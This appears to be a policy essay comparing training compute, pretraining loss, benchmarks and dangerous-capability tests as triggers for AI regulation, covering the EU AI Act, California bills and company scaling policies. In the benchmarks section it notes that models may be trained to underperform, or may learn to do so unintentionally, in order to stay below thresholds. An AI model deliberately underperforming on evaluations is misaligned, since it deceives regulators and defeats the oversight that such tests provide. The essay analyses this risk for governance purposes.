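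Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether the ranking stayed stable when they left out benchmarks. About 96% of pairs of models stayed in the same order when any one benchmark was left out, and 90% to 94% did when any two were. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. This is fair for the ranking as a whole, but a trigger depends on how the method scores models near the threshold. Mistral Large missed the threshold by 0.05, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, or about three more correct answers out of 198, would have made up the difference.

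More seriously, the example ranks DeepSeek-R1 31st of 33, far below the older DeepSeek-V3, because R1 kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point this out and describe the data as a proof of concept. Another result also looks wrong. Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, scores 73% on the hardest MATH problems, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 57%. The 73% may be one of the few missing results that the researchers estimated. Such errors do little harm in a research table, but a regulator who relied on the R1 result would have exempted one of the strongest models of its time.

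A provider might deliberately produce low scores by training a model to do badly or testing it carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and would let the regulator's result override the provider's if the regulator got better performance with the same method. They also expect concern for reputation to discourage deliberate low scores, since low published scores put off customers. This deterrent is weaker if the regulator keeps the results private, or if a provider reports one set of scores to the regulator and advertises another obtained with better tools.

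They recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months because benchmarks can become saturated, as they thought HumanEval might already have been by May 2025. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold would normally rise at each revision, and an unchanged model could then leave the category.

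### California's abandoned benchmark clause

California came close to writing a benchmark test into law in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of "covered models" to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. The April version, the California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024, on benchmarks "commonly used to quantify the general performance of state-of-the-art foundation models".

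The date mattered because training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. If by 2027 a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model from 2024 with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the benchmark clause would cover the new model even though the compute rule would not. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, notes that the bill's sponsor had agreed to remove "in 2024" from the compute rule, where it remained by mistake from earlier drafting. The April text kept the date only in the benchmark clause.

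Developers could also have used benchmarks to claim an exemption before training a model. The model would have qualified if it was expected to score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or another exempt model, and to have no greater general capability. Developers would have had to certify their claims under penalty of perjury.

The clause would have been hard to apply because the bill did not name the benchmarks and the comparison was with a kind of model that barely existed, if at all. A later analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes its targets as models so advanced that they "are not yet known to exist". A developer would therefore have had to forecast the new model's scores and estimate those of a hypothetical one.

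By June, legislators had dropped the clause. The new definition required both more than 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The Assembly committee then proposed removing the exemption and letting a state agency change the compute number starting in 2027. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, confirms that the final bill gave the agency this power. The agency could not change the cost threshold, which rose only with inflation.

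The blogger thezvi called this "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, because the bill would originally have covered more models as methods improved but would now cover fewer as computing became cheaper. The post cites a rough estimate that 10²⁶ operations already cost about $70 million. At that price, a developer could use 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations without being covered, and the limit would rise as prices fell. The change made the rule much easier to apply, since companies know what they spend on computing. It also answered opponents who said the bill would burden small firms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

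The state laws that followed kept the compute threshold and dropped the benchmark test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold that reflects whether a company can afford to comply rather than what its models can do. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the same pattern and takes effect in January 2027.

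None of these triggers uses loss. Article 51 comes closest, because its word "indicators" is broad enough for the Commission to add a measure based on loss. The expert proposal doesn't suggest adding one.

### Effective compute in company policies

Several of AI developers' early safety policies relied on measuring models during training. Developers had to decide how often to repeat expensive tests for dangerous abilities. Raw compute would have been a poor basis for the schedule, because a better training method can improve a model without extra compute. Effective compute accounts for both raw compute and improvements in training methods.

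Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in its version 2.1, required a full round of testing once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had it. A model met that description in either of two ways:

- its effective compute was at least four times as high, judged by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks;
- six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

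A K-fold increase in effective compute meant that a pretrained model had improved as much as if Anthropic had trained the older model with K times the compute. For example, a developer that doubled its training compute and found a method that halved the compute needed for any given result would have increased effective compute fourfold.

The definition did not name loss, but Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining using a weighted collection of datasets on subjects such as coding and science. The natural way to measure a partly trained base model on a dataset is to compute its loss on that text, so the tracking probably relied largely on loss in practice. The policy described the method as an open research question and allowed for it to be replaced.

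If the trigger used ordinary loss, it would have had to detect a drop of less than 2%, because quadrupling the compute at Chinchilla's size lowers loss by only that much. A company can detect so small a change in its own models by keeping the text and the tokenizer fixed. The small drop also shows why Anthropic chose datasets related to the risks, since gains in a rare skill can disappear in an average over all text.

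The calendar rule addressed another weakness of pretraining loss, which doesn't measure how much fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools improve a finished model. Anthropic admitted that it had no metric for these improvements, so it based the rule on elapsed months.

The policy used effective compute to decide when to pause training as well as when to run tests. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another with equal or greater capabilities until its security met the required standard. During pretraining, it would compare the two models' effective compute and pause if the new model reached the old one's level.

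The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations and a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin measured in compute. Anthropic later reported, on the web page where it records changes to the policy, that one round of evaluations in the first year had finished three days late. It also reported that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. The company conceded that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in the next version, partly to avoid rushed testing.

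OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar schedules with different multiples. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Nobody had shown that two, four or six was the right multiple, and the spread suggests the companies were guessing. If a company's effective compute grew steadily to a hundred times its starting level, a multiple of two would have led to six rounds of testing, a multiple of four to three, and a multiple of six to two. Both companies moved away from fixed multiples in their 2025 revisions and tied testing more to new models and significant changes in capability.

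In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as Version 3, which centres on regular Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. If Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Applying this test takes more judgement than checking for a fourfold increase did, but Anthropic can consider everything known about the finished model, including the effects of post-training.

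The new version also created a reason to measure the speed of AI progress. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace. Readers were unsure whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the growth in AI capabilities. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that it meant the latter.

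### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published five days after that clarification, introduced an index to help decide whether progress had sped up. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built in the same way but mostly from internal benchmarks. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Its values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's, because only a few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones.

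Anthropic measures acceleration by plotting the index against time for its models that set a new record. It chooses a breakpoint, fits one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the breakpoint and 20 after it, the slope ratio would be 2. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

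All of these ratios indicate faster progress, but the range is too wide to conclude much more. The policy's example of dramatic acceleration is a doubling. The lowest estimate is just short of that, and the highest is more than twice as large. The later line also rests on very few models, so a single strong release can make it much steeper. Anthropic reports that the bend remained when it removed groups of models or benchmarks, although its size varied considerably.

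The shortage of hard benchmarks adds to the uncertainty. Most benchmarks in the index are below Mythos Preview's level, and a near-perfect score gives little information about how far a model's ability exceeds the test's difficulty. Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars therefore account for the effect of dropping some existing benchmarks, but not for the lack of harder ones. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty.

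Anthropic intends the index to rule out acceleration, reasoning that if overall progress has not sped up, AI is unlikely to be speeding it up. This mostly holds, though a slowdown in another source of progress could hide AI's help. If the index starts rising faster, someone has to find out why. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's most direct evidence is that it traced the identifiable gains to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had not given them significant help. This evidence would be decisive if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic considers the details of the research sensitive and has shared more of them only with external reviewers.

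Anthropic also points out that a bend in the slope that ends at Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building that model, so any AI contribution came from earlier models. That is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview. But it also means that the index could not rule out that Mythos Preview speeds up AI progress, because any acceleration it caused would appear only in its successors.

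Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff about productivity. They reported a wide range of gains from using Mythos Preview, typically to about four times their output without AI. Anthropic estimates that this raises the pace of progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. If the pace grows as a fixed power of productivity, that implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain would speed progress up by about 30%. The conclusion depends heavily on that exponent, for which the system card gives no derivation, and on how accurately people judge their own productivity.

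In the first weeks, some employees claimed that the model had made major discoveries on its own. Anthropic checked these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases, the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic instead based its final decision mainly on its staff's extensive use of Mythos Preview, which did not seem close to replacing them, particularly the senior ones. The company's older automated tests could no longer help, because the model exceeded their thresholds for top human performance. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software.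 Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

The index prompted an investigation, but people then made a judgement on other evidence, so the index itself did not trigger any duty. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it states that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this.

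Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, applied the index again. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (95% interval 157.3 to 165.4), while the best version of Mythos Preview had scored 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8). Both scores were above the older trend by a similar amount. Anthropic argues that if AI had begun to accelerate its own development, the newer model would have been further above the trend. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the old rate.

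The scores fit that account, but they don't exclude a moderate acceleration. The two models' scores differ by 2.4 points, while the intervals are 8.1 points wide for Mythos 5 and 6.6 for Mythos Preview. METR tested Mythos 5 before its release and also thought the model was roughly on trend, but METR's tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. As before, Anthropic gave the most weight to its staff's experience of working with the model. The index, which had earlier been a possible warning, was now supporting evidence that the threshold was still some way off.

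## Would loss or benchmark scores make better triggers than training compute?

Training compute would work better than either loss or benchmark scores for first deciding whether a model needs a closer look. Compute is a crude sign of danger, but developers know it before training and can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. Benchmarks are more useful once there is a finished model to test. Loss is good for comparing one company's models, but it would be hard to turn into a rule for all companies.

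### What a trigger has to do

Safety duties that apply during training, such as protecting a model from theft, need a trigger that a developer can calculate in advance. For duties that apply at release, a result from the finished model is early enough. Outsiders should be able to check the measure used as a trigger, because companies have an incentive to conclude that a law doesn't cover them. The measure should be hard to change without changing what the model can do, and it should mean much the same in five years as it does now. The trigger should also catch nearly all dangerous models without catching so many harmless ones that regulators can't examine them carefully.

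| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Aggregate benchmarks | Direct tests of dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is it known? | Before training | During training | After training | After training |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, with hardware records | Only with access to the base model | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, with access and specialists |
| Is it hard to game? | Fairly | Fairly, if the text stays secret | No | No |
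| Does it keep its meaning? | No, because methods improve | Partly | Until scores near the maximum | Until the tests or threats go out of date |
| Does it pick out dangerous models? | Roughly | Roughly | Somewhat better | Best, for the dangers tested |

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, rated a longer list of measures and reached similar judgements. They rated compute "high" for ease of measurement, resistance to gaming and checkability, but only "medium" for correlation with risk, compared with "medium to high" for loss and capability tests. The difference between compute and loss is doubtful, though, because they also write that effective compute based on loss is only as good a sign of risk as training compute.

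### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.9 and nothing else connected the four quantities, compute would correlate with risk at about 0.73.

Supporters of compute thresholds defend them on practical grounds. Companies plan large training runs carefully, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. With a given method, a company that uses less compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model. A compute threshold also spares most small organisations because large runs are expensive. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10²⁵-FLOP training run cost about $7 million.

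*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, also concludes that crossing the threshold should start an examination, and that other evidence should decide what restrictions follow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise describes compute as an initial filter at best.

Outsiders can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time or, independently, by using the usual formula based on parameters and tokens. An Nvidia A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so reaching 10²⁵ would take about 5,300 of them ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips never run at full speed throughout. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a report for the European Commission's research centre, recommends that developers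 submit both estimates. Regulators would investigate large disagreements between the two, as well as models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

For now, this advantage is mostly potential. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' own reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

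### The case against compute

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. She also shows that small models increasingly beat large ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they use parameter counts rather than training compute. By the usual formula, training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than Chinchilla took, though Chinchilla has nearly nine times as many parameters. Some small models do well because developers train them for longer, and a compute threshold counts that extra training.

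But better training methods are a problem for a fixed compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a result that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²³ three years later. Hooker proposes basing the threshold on an index of several measures and adjusting it each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but the threshold would rise as models improved, so new models as capable as those it once covered would no longer be covered.

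Epoch AI raises three further problems. First, some operations add much more ability than others, as the gains from reasoning training show. Second, the official total may leave out some of the compute that developers use. In distillation, for example, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", but regulators usually count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Third, tools such as web search and coding software make a model more capable after training has finished.

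Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Reasoning training has made that advice out of date. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, now recommend counting all compute that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, unless there is a specific reason to exclude it.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, studied four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold.

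| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on selected data | A small but measurable general gain once fine-tuning reaches about 14% of the original compute |
| Reuse | Trains a new model with the help of an existing one | Up to 10 times less training compute |
| Expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20% to 76% less training compute |
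| More computation per answer | Lets the model work for longer on each question | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer |

If reuse reduced compute by the largest estimated amount, a model that would have needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from scratch could be trained with 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. Developers also use most of these techniques simply to save money, so a model below the threshold isn't evidence of evasion. The EU already counts compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data, which partly closes the loophole.

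Computation per answer is harder to regulate than training compute because users can increase it after a model's release. Its cost still limits misuse, since an attacker has to pay for every attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that training thresholds miss systems that become capable through computation per answer, but supports the thresholds as a way to screen models early.

### How many models would each threshold catch?

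At the end of 2024, by Pistillo and Villalobos's count, about 20 models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. On this forecast, even a threshold of 10²⁶ would eventually cover far more than 20 models.

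A threshold that moves with the largest training run would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. But the largest runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, so if the threshold were always a tenth of the largest run, the largest model would fall below it about a year and a half after release, even though its abilities hadn't changed. A law could keep models covered once they had qualified, but regulators would then have more models to supervise every year.

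Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It should rise with the frontier if the aim is to find the newest and least understood models. If the aim is to find every model above a fixed level of ability, it should fall as methods improve, which would bring in many more developers. Erben and colleagues add that a given ability may become less dangerous over time as society adapts, for instance by using AI for defence.

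### Loss as a trigger

Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it accounts for better training methods. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model will still trigger a loss threshold. Developers can also forecast their own models' losses fairly accurately before training.

A loss trigger would have to rely on tiny differences. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, with 20 tokens per parameter, increasing training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP lowers the loss only from about 1.91 to 1.88 nats per token. The choice of training data can change the loss by more than that. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' small Llama models differed by as much as 0.17 nats in text loss, and the one with the lowest loss wasn't the best at tasks. The effect may be smaller in frontier models, but a loss trigger could still apply to the weaker of two models and exempt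 the stronger one.

A regulator would also need to score every developer's models on the same text, in bits per byte. The text would have to be secret, since a developer who knew it could train a model to predict that kind of text badly, and a leak could contaminate other models' training data. Secrecy would be awkward because the regulator would need either access to unreleased models or a secure way to run the text on a company's computers. A replacement text would have a different entropy, so the regulator would have to run a set of older models on both texts to reset the threshold.

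Even on a perfect text, pretraining loss would miss the gains from post-training, which the EU's compute total at least partly reflects. Measuring loss after post-training could be worse, because fine-tuning often raises a model's loss while making it more useful. Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for decisions inside companies but not for regulation, and the same advice makes sense for loss.

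### Benchmarks and the reward for scoring low

Benchmarks measure the finished model, so a benchmark threshold can catch a model trained with fairly little compute, such as Qwen2.5-72B, an example given by Hobbhahn and colleagues. But the scores come too late to trigger duties during training, and forecasts of them are least reliable for new abilities.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that saturated, contaminated or strategically designed tests are a poor foundation for regulation. When a test saturates, a trigger set at a score of 65% still catches a model that scores 95%. But nearly every new model eventually passes 65% too, so the trigger no longer helps regulators decide which models to examine.

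Developers usually want high scores, but if a high score triggers burdensome duties, they have a reason to want a low one. They can easily get it by using weak prompts, withholding tools, choosing unfavourable tests or limiting the length of answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored misleadingly low in Hobbhahn and colleagues' data because it ran out of tokens, and a developer could produce the same result on purpose. Companies can also train models to underperform, and a model might learn to do so without anyone intending it. Unlike cutting training compute, these methods can lower the score without making the model less capable for its users. Regulators can reduce the problem by running the tests themselves, but they need the staff and access to do it well.

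Direct tests of dangerous abilities have the same weakness, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability. But of the four measures, they are the closest to what a safety law is meant to prevent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9 of 12 published company policies had thresholds for dangerous capabilities. These thresholds differ, and many rely on private tests, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model has crossed one.

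Anterola and colleagues propose translating the companies' thresholds for misuse into a common unit:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year with a 1% chance of success, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million. If a model doubles both the number of attacks and the chance of success, the expected harm rises to $40 million, so the model adds $30 million. The added harm also depends on how the company releases the model, because users of a downloadable model can remove its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues applied this method to cyberattacks using illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number.

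For AI that automates AI research, they propose a trigger based on how quickly scores rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, much as Anthropic uses its own version of the index. This would give companies a shared standard, but the result would depend on the benchmarks and supporting software. The trigger would also detect an acceleration only after progress had begun to speed up.

### A narrow model with a potentially dangerous skill

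Compute, loss and general benchmarks all work best as triggers if danger grows with general ability, which may not be true of specialised models. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine a model that designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. It doesn't process human language, so general benchmarks and loss on ordinary text can't measure its abilities.

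ESM3's reported training compute is 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the EU threshold. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. The usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for that model, so the figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. That would strengthen their case against relying on compute, because the smallest version is the one people can freely download, and it would have used far less compute than they report.

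The AI Act also requires a model to count as general-purpose before it can count as having systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission generally expects a general-purpose model to have been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 doesn't fit this description, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the inputs the Commission may consider.

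It is less certain that ESM3 is dangerous. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier. For example, an attacker with a 50% chance at each step would succeed 0.8% of the time, and raising the chance to 70% on those four steps would increase this to 3%. But their ratings of the steps are subjective, and attackers would still need materials and a laboratory. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk, and others who expect AI to help attackers substantially.

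The quickest remedy they suggest is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 individually. It could also revise its guidelines. Amending the Act would be more robust but slower, and export controls could cover transfers outside the EU. Another option is a lower compute threshold for biological models, but Heim and Koessler doubt it would work well. Researchers know less about how these tools improve with scale, and the tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, so the rule could cover many organisations.

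### Combining triggers in stages

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. The case for combining compute with such measures is strong, because compute is known early and tests are more informative later. Heim and Koessler suggest that a crude measure should trigger only fairly light duties, while a more accurate one can justify burdensome restrictions.

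The main proposals fit together as follows:

1. A developer that plans to exceed the compute threshold notifies the regulator and protects the model from theft. Erben and colleagues suggest doing this three to four weeks before training.
2. After training, the developer reports the actual compute and benchmark results, which help the regulator decide which models to examine first.
3. Before release, specialists test the most important models for dangerous abilities. The results determine the safeguards, and the developer can drop early precautions that prove unnecessary.

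A general compute threshold would miss some models that need scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests using several thresholds, one for general capability and others for particular areas of risk, and meeting any one of them would be enough. A biological threshold could catch a model like ESM3, and a benchmark threshold could catch a general model trained with unusually little compute.

Screening models in stages saves work, but each stage can miss dangerous models. Suppose 10 of 200 new models are dangerous, and the compute filter flags nine of them along with 31 harmless ones. Specialists then have to test 40 models instead of 200. If their tests detect 90% of the dangerous models that reach them, they will find about eight of the ten. Extra thresholds could catch the dangerous model that the compute filter missed, but they would also send more harmless models to the specialists.

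The process would be expensive to run. Regulators would need staff who could design new tests and repeat a company's results, and developers would have to give them secure access to unreleased models. Thorough testing could also delay releases. If regulators tried to avoid delays by examining every model quickly, they would lose much of the benefit of having a filter.
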